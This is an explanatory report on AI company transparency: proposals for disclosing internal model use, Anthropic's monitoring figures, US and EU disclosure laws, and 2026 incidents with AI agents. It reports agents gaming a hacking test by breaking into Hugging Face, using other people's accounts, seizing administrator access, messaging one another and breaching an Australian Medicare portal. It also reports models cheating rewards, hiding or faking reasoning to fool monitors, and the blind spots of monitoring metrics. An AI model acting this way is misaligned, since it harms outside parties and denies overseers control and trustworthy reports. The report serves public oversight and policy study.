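| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, how far their abilities differ, how they score on AI research tests, and their share of internal computing | To track how fast AI is advancing inside the company | Reveals strategy, and may push rivals to speed up; the tests are hard to run |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they run unsteered, and how many changes to the training pipeline an expert reviews | To judge how serious an internal accident could be | Reveals ways of working, and may attract criticism |
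| Safeguards | Which safeguards apply, how the company has tried to break them, and how the models score on tests of misalignment | To find weaknesses the company has missed | May help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, rules for staff, which behaviour the company watches for, and how often it reviews all this | To judge the risk of abuse by insiders | May embarrass the company, and discourage it from looking closely |

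The last of these drawbacks complicates the case for disclosure, because a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to investigate. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which would reduce the embarrassment but also tell the public less. They also worry that a company might use a rival's weaker practices to excuse its own.

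If a company will not answer everything, they would start with four questions:

- Which concerning behaviours does it monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The paper recommends that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. System cards are less suitable because they appear only when a company releases a model, and they may leave out internal work unrelated to that release. The paper does not estimate how much staff time the reports would take, though it predicts that most of that time would go into setting them up.

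Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators can later use their published statements. This is reassuring only if someone eventually sees the evidence. A company can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing what to measure and how to define it.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

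On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed figures about its internal use of AI. News coverage focused on the company's report that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

The figure uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and described by Raj in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

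"Leads" is therefore slightly misleading. In ordinary speech, the person who leads a research project decides what to investigate, but a model at AL4 can be carrying out someone else's idea. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that choosing the problem belongs to AL5. Readers who saw only the headline could easily have thought that Claude was in charge of a quarter of Anthropic's research.

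Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Modest error in the ratings could change the result considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude leads 200 of 1,000 tasks. A rater that correctly identifies 90% of those tasks, and wrongly includes 10% of the other 800, will count 180 + 80 = 260 tasks, or 26% instead of the true 20%.

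The February figure limits how large this error could be, because a rater that wrongly promoted 10% of tasks that month would have produced a figure of at least 10%, not less than 1%. This limit depends on Anthropic having used the same rater and criteria in both months. It is also weaker if more of the August work was close to the line between AL3 and AL4, where mistakes are most likely. The rise looks too large to be explained by rating errors alone, but the 26% figure is less precise than it appears.

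To reproduce the figure, an outsider would need:

- the list of tasks, and the rule Anthropic used to select them
- the weight of each task, since a share of tasks can differ greatly from a share of working hours
- the criteria for telling AL3 from AL4, with the rating model's version and instructions
- a random sample of the underlying records, for people to rate independently

Anthropic could probably publish the rating criteria and the weighting rule without revealing much. But the records presumably contain research secrets and employees' private messages, so a reviewer would have to read them in confidence. If human raters agreed with Claude on most of the sample, the figure would deserve much more weight.

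Even without such a check, work records are probably better evidence than surveys asking employees how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February risk report, cited research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The general direction is also consistent with METR's November assessment. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that assessment found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

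### Watching 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic says that an online monitor checks all their actions before they happen. The company analysed more than a billion decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. These figures are an improvement on the executive summary of the Opus 5 system card, which gave a rate without a total.

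A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human. Having software handle the rest may be unavoidable with so many agents, but it makes the human reviewers depend heavily on the software to choose the right 50.

Anthropic evaluates its monitoring by coverage, latency and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). These are roughly how much activity the monitors check, how quickly they check it and how much they pass on for review. None of them shows how much bad behaviour the monitors miss. Suppose all 21,000 blocks were justified. The published rate would be the same whether the monitor caught 90% of bad decisions and missed about 2,300, or caught half and missed 21,000.

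A company can estimate how often its monitor misses bad actions by planting some and counting how many it catches. This is why Charnock and colleagues ask how a developer has tested its safeguards, as well as which safeguards it has.

A company's claims about monitoring coverage also depend on what it includes. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier meant to catch dangerous biological requests did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people had 133 million conversations on that system. A setting intended for internal tests had switched off both the blocking and the labels that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it still held, and staff checked 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk.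 They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

Anthropic had published a risk report in February 2026, while the classifier was still off, but that report did not cover the contractor system, so readers could not have learned of the problem from it. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the problem later. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring because the company had volunteered so many of its mistakes. His view assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst ones, which he had no way to check.

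Anthropic also reported that in one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Safety work here includes alignment research, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so it is broader than "safety monitoring", the term Ghaffary uses in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

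Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs a lot of human effort but little computing. The estimates also depend on what counts as safety research, since some work, such as testing whether a model follows instructions, can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Figures from a single week chosen by the company cannot establish much, but repeating the measurement with a fixed definition would show whether safety work was keeping up. Anthropic says it will continue to publish the figures and will bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices.

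None of the three measurements shows what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, which Charnock and colleagues ask about. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. A company in this position will be tempted to review less, so the proportion reviewed would be one of the most useful figures for outsiders to have.

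OpenAI has publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents, which teams handle the alerts and how employees can raise concerns. These descriptions cover the intended process. Anthropic's figures add some information about what happened, at least as far as its monitors detected it.

### When a model becomes harder to monitor

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought works only if the written reasoning is reasonably complete and accurate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model outperformed earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring, which could make it harder to know what it was thinking or doing.

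This makes monitoring figures hard to compare over time. For example, an old model might break the rules 100 times in a million actions, and the monitor might catch 80 of them. A new model might break the rules 150 times in a million actions, but because its reasoning reveals less, the monitor catches only 60. The company could truthfully report that flagged behaviour had fallen by a quarter, even though rule-breaking had risen by half.

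A figure for flagged behaviour is therefore much more useful alongside a measure of how well the monitor can read that model. Without that measure, a falling rate could mean either that the model is misbehaving less or that the monitor is missing more. OpenAI published something like this measure in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the idea is practical.

### What customers are told

Businesses and public bodies that build on a frontier model have more to lose than casual users, but they usually see little more of the developer's internal evidence. They can read the system card and terms of use and test the model's answers, but they cannot inspect the monitoring logs or the training pipeline.

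Customers may not easily be able to tell which version they have. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use and for building into other products. Six days later it began offering a version for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A manager who tried the model in ChatGPT would not necessarily learn how it would behave in the company's own software. Customers need to know whether a name refers to one fixed set of weights or to whatever the developer currently supplies, and whether the developer can change the filters around the model separately.

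Undisclosed changes to a model matter most where nobody reads each answer. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 Economic Index that 77% of business use through its API followed automation patterns, in which customers hand a task to the model instead of working through it with the model.

For example, a benefits office that uses a model to draft decision letters could check for changes by having staff mark 200 recent letters each month. If the model normally gets 90% right, the score can change by about six percentage points from one month to the next by chance alone. An update that raised the error rate from 10% to 14% would often go unnoticed, though it would add 40 faulty letters per thousand. If a claimant appealed a year later, the office would also need to know which version of the model had drafted the letter, and might want to run that version again.

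A public body can avoid part of this problem by using a model with downloadable weights, since the developer cannot alter the body's own copy. But the body would then have to run and secure the model itself, and might have to accept a less capable one.

Customers have to rely more on the developer's word about what happens to their data. Anthropic (2026) says it uses a "privacy-preserving" method to study conversations on its consumer site and traffic through its own API, which comes mostly from businesses. Customers can read about the method but cannot see what happens to their own records. A contract may promise deletion or forbid training on the data, which gives the customer a legal claim if the developer breaks the promise, but the customer has to discover the breach before it can act on that claim.

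A customer can test the system's refusals but cannot see whether the developer is logging and reviewing suspicious traffic for misuse. The failure in Anthropic's contractor system did not involve customers, but it shows that a safeguard can be off for most of a year at a company that intended to have it on. A large bank might be able to negotiate for notice of changes, a guaranteed period on one version and prompt reports of incidents, but a small town council probably has to accept the standard terms.

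### Models the public cannot use

The gap between public and internal models became more visible in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but gave it only to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic said the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous for general release. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way to advertise "most powerful", and whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Outsiders had little evidence to rule out either explanation.

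On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more capable than their products, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) summarises the employees' two main worries. More capable models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, even when this meant getting around safety barriers. Some also showed less of their reasoning, or gave false reasoning to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. Some researchers thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use.

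Readers can't tell from anonymous accounts like these how large the gap is or how often the models misbehaved. But this many sources across two rival companies are harder to dismiss than one unhappy employee. Marketing is also a less convincing explanation here than it was in April, because some of the employees said that executives had lost touch with the seriousness of the risks. The companies' replies are consistent with parts of these accounts. Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen safety, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes it as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases, but neither company announced a general halt.

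Outsiders can sometimes check what an internal model can do. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified it. People can accept a proof that a computer has checked line by line without trusting Anthropic. But the proof does not show whether the model obeys its restrictions, and no similar test exists for that.

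The gap also affects how fast AI seems to be advancing. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including recent internal models raised one estimate of the speedup in progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The change is modest and the estimate is uncertain, but people outside the companies could not have made the correction themselves.

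Even when a company says it has paused work on its models, outsiders have difficulty confirming it. OpenAI stated on 18 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got past its network restrictions. It now requires frontier training environments to be isolated from the internet, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The public has only OpenAI's word for the dates and the isolation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's new controls and pauses were a welcome first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

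Charnock and colleagues most want companies to disclose four things, including how internal models differ from public ones. In November, much of this information came from anonymous employees. System cards will not provide it if companies keep their best models internal, because there may be no release to prompt one. The public would then depend on periodic reports, such as the 90-day ones the paper proposes, or on further leaks.

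## Disclosure laws and how companies have complied

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to send the state periodic reports on their internal models, but the public does not see the reports. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of the bill's wording, and the European Union has its own rules.

SB 53's opening findings claim that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from access to information about what frontier models can do, and New York's legislators repeated the claim. Experiments give it only mixed support. But much of SB 53 is meant to ensure that someone in government learns of serious dangers, which could be useful even if trust in the companies did not increase.

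### Who has to disclose

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish basic facts about them and report serious incidents, but the Act sets fines only for large developers.

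Outsiders can't easily tell which models pass the threshold, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, since it told California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify that they apply.

All three state laws are about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company could comply fully without disclosing anything about AI's effect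 on jobs, which polls suggest is one of the public's main worries.

### What the public gets and what only the authorities get

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. A company can still drop a promise, but if that materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

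Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they release it. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing anything about its safety tests. If it did the same with a large model today, it would probably break the law.

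A company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, so a company that keeps its best model internal doesn't have to publish a report on it. It must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. New York and Illinois have similar rules, but companies there need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

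The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to give technical documentation to the European Commission's AI Office when it asks. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of these most capable models.

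| Law | What the public sees | What only the authorities receive | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
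| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same documents, a list of registered developers, and yearly incident data from 2028 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028) | The same as New York, with incident data from 2029, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | The same | The same as New York | The same as New York |
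| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, incident reports and, under the Code, full frameworks and model reports | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The start of the reporting period matters as much as its length. Suppose a company suspects on a Monday that a serious incident has occurred and takes three weeks to confirm it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, gives the company 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so New York could receive a report by Thursday. California gives companies 15 days from "discovering" the incident. If that means confirming it, California might not receive a report until about five weeks after the first suspicion.

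The three states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Theft of the model weights does not count by itself unless it results in death or injury, even though protecting the weights is one of the ten subjects that a framework must cover. The EU's Code is stricter and gives its signatories five days to report stolen weights.

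The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Private companies must name everyone who owns at least 5%. The new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can write rules that require further publication without another act of the legislature.

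### Who checks a redaction

All three states let companies redact their published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the original for five years.

This rule helps readers notice when a company is withholding something, as Milgrom's theory about silence requires. A reader who sees "access procedures removed for cybersecurity reasons" at least knows the company has such procedures and wrote them down. But a company doesn't have to point out topics it never wrote about.

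The company also makes the first decision about which redactions are necessary. SB 53 does not provide for anyone outside the company to routinely compare the published version with the original, so the attorney general would need some reason to ask for the original. A company that redacted an embarrassing test result as a trade secret would probably not be caught unless an employee complained.

Illinois partly solves this problem by requiring an audit. From 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year and give them all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can make auditors read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing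 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

The auditor may see more than the state does. The Act requires the company to send the redacted audit report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and lets both request access to the report "with redactions". They would therefore depend on an auditor whom the company chose and paid. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result. The company must also publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, which makes it harder to try several auditors and publish only a favourable verdict.

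*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. In its report, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and state whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's disclosure rules, which include following its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the company's models are safe. A company could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework. This is likely to matter, because Stelling and colleagues gave a low score to every framework they graded.

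### Employees who report problems

Employees can reveal false statements or unjustified redactions that no outsider would find. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing "covered employees" who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share these reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director the employee has accused.

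The protection is fairly strong for people who qualify. An employee who sues must show that reporting the problem contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, under the demanding "clear and convincing evidence" standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating before the case ends, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

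SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while doing other work might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention journalists. The employees who told Axios in November about dangerous unreleased models could not have relied on it for those conversations.

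Illinois copied much of this section, including the anonymous channel, but not California's rule about the burden of proof. New York's final Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there have to rely on general employment law. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees. This may show whether people are using the protections.

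### Training-data summaries in Europe

The EU rule on training data gives a clearer picture of compliance because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. The duty began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz developed a way to grade these summaries in a peer-reviewed study, which they described in March 2026 in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They found only five summaries to review, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

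The study found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, but this was far less than the official form requires. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of the year between the duty taking effect and the Commission being able to enforce it. They also question how seriously some signatories take the Code of Practice, which emphasises the same summary.

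The results show that the task is manageable, since small teams completed it. It is less clear whether the leading companies could do it with as little legal risk. An open-source project that has already published its data reveals nothing new by summarising it, while a company facing copyright claims may give its opponents useful evidence.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand information and impose fines. Since the study, at least one leading developer, Anthropic, has published a summary, which covers Claude Opus 5. It is unclear whether that summary would meet the law's requirements, because it is vague about the websites Anthropic crawled. If the Commission accepts it, other companies will have little reason to disclose more. If the Commission rejects it, it will have to explain how much detail the law requires, which would help companies and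 people trying to find out whether their work is in the training data.

It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used its new powers against a leading developer. It may start with private requests for information, in which case outsiders would not know whether it had begun to act.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but apparently not for breaking SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation in August, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. His office served an investigative subpoena at the end of September and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

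The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither that article nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions SB 53, California's disclosure law. The case is therefore evidence that the state is willing to act against a frontier developer, but not that SB 53 works.

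California may have had practical reasons to sue under an older law rather than SB 53. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking only $2,500 per violation. But the state also wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, and SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The older law can also cover unsafe testing that doesn't meet SB 53's definition of an incident.

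Part of the case concerns disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, and that nobody knows the full extent of its violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled yet. If the state wins on the deception claim, companies will have more reason to make their safety promises accurate, but they may make fewer of them.

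SB 53 creates a similar incentive by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban also covers statements outside the documents the Act requires, so a blog post or an interview could break it. The exception protects honest mistakes, but it may be hard to prove that an inaccurate claim about internal monitoring was not one.

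### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finished a framework for testing these models by the start of August, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still confidential and that nobody knew when the White House might publish it.

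Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". The public cannot tell from his statement what the government tested or whether it found anything wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to release the framework.

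The government has good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and questions about weapons might themselves be dangerous. But neither reason applies to a list of the models tested or a general description of what counts as a pass. Testing that discloses nothing can verify a company's claims, and it may lead companies to fix problems and so make their models safer, but it gives the public little basis for trusting them more. In a recent CBS News poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought that government policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately.

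On 29 September, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally binding, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure but not a fine. From 2028, Illinois will be able to fine large developers that skip their yearly audit.

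Even so, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. A company that falsely told the public it was following the Accord might violate SB 53's ban on certain misleading statements, or face a deception claim like the one against OpenAI. Much would depend on how precisely it had described its practices.

### The burden on companies

Opponents of state laws often complain about the "patchwork" of different rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for the state AI laws that Illinois has added to. A company operating in all three states will soon have two deadlines for incident reports, three agencies to send documents to, and two registration systems. Even a company trying to comply could be fined for a mistake made under pressure.

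The complaint is partly right, but the three laws share their main definitions and require frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. One system card can satisfy all three, and a company that prepares for New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's. The states also let companies satisfy incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal law that state agencies have approved. The paperwork seems small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Illinois's audit will cost more, because staff will have to gather evidence and answer questions, but it will provide information that the other documents cannot.

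The risk to secrets is more serious. State agencies will hold summaries of how companies use their most powerful models and what might go wrong, which would interest competitors and foreign governments. All three laws exempt these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, and require officials to restrict access to the internal-use reports. These rules would not stop a competent hacker, but companies can choose what to put in the summaries and can leave out the details an attacker would want most.

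### The case that the laws ask too little

Critics on the other side can point to what legislators cut from SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

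New York's law became weaker too. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the legislature's bill with a text almost identical to SB 53, which California had already changed at the request of powerful AI developers, according to City & State New York (2025). Hochul wanted California's 15-day deadline, but legislators got it reduced to 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

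The American fines are also small. A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million for the same company. A large company might rationally accept the occasional American fine to protect a valuable secret, although bad publicity and the risk of a wider investigation would make this less attractive.

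The better defence of these laws is that they are a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as starting with "structured transparency" to build evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. This makes sense if the reports contain enough evidence to learn from. California's first yearly summary of critical incidents, due in January 2027, will anonymise and combine the details. If it shows few or no incidents, the public won't be able to tell whether the companies had a safe year, failed to report incidents, or had problems that didn't meet the definition of a critical incident.

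## What incidents revealed, and when the public was told

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into computer systems they had no permission to use, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. These incidents are a good test of openness because a company has something to lose by reporting them. When a company reports one late, outsiders can learn more from the reason for the delay than from its length. Better monitoring would help a company that didn't notice what its agents were doing, but not one that knew and kept quiet.

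| Incident | When it happened | Company found it | Company told those affected | Public learned of it | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
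| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | From 24 May, for about two months | Weeks before 4 September | Had not done so, according to the site's host | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google agents in outside systems | May | – | – | September | The press |
| Six less serious OpenAI cases | From October 2025 | Mostly between 25 May and 9 August | – | 16 September | OpenAI |

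The company responsible spoke first in only two of the six rows.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

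Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced on 16 July that an AI agent was responsible, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agent when stolen credentials it had found matched those Hugging Face was investigating. Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI disclosed it quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after.

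OpenAI had missed several chances to understand the problem sooner. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led them to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. OpenAI shut the store down and added protections, but it resumed the tests on 7 July, and the intrusion began four days later. In the report, OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

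The monitors raised the alarm at least twice before the attack, but people misjudged what they were seeing. Anthropic's published measures of its monitoring would not reveal this kind of failure.

OpenAI's statement of 21 July left out the warnings from May, June and early July. They became public five weeks later in the technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the report mainly because it included them. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary and may not yet have connected the earlier alerts. But anyone who read only the first statement would have thought the company's security team had performed well.

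### The Medicare portal

The Australian case involved an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. It got into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government said the portal did not hold any. Investigators also examined whether the agent had affected three other public bodies, including the Victorian state health department, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

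OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the Medicare portal breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days because it dates the breach in California time (18 June) and the email in Australian time (10 September). In Australia, the breach happened early on 19 June. The email arrived there at 2.42am on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California.

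Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. Its dates show three stages in the delay between the breach and its public disclosure. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so monitoring missed it for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told the government. Another 14 days passed before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

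OpenAI says it waited the 29 days so that it could finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short warning would have let Services Australia, which runs the portal, start fixing the weakness. The agency's staff confirmed that the weakness existed on 15 September, so it had apparently been open to other intruders all that time.

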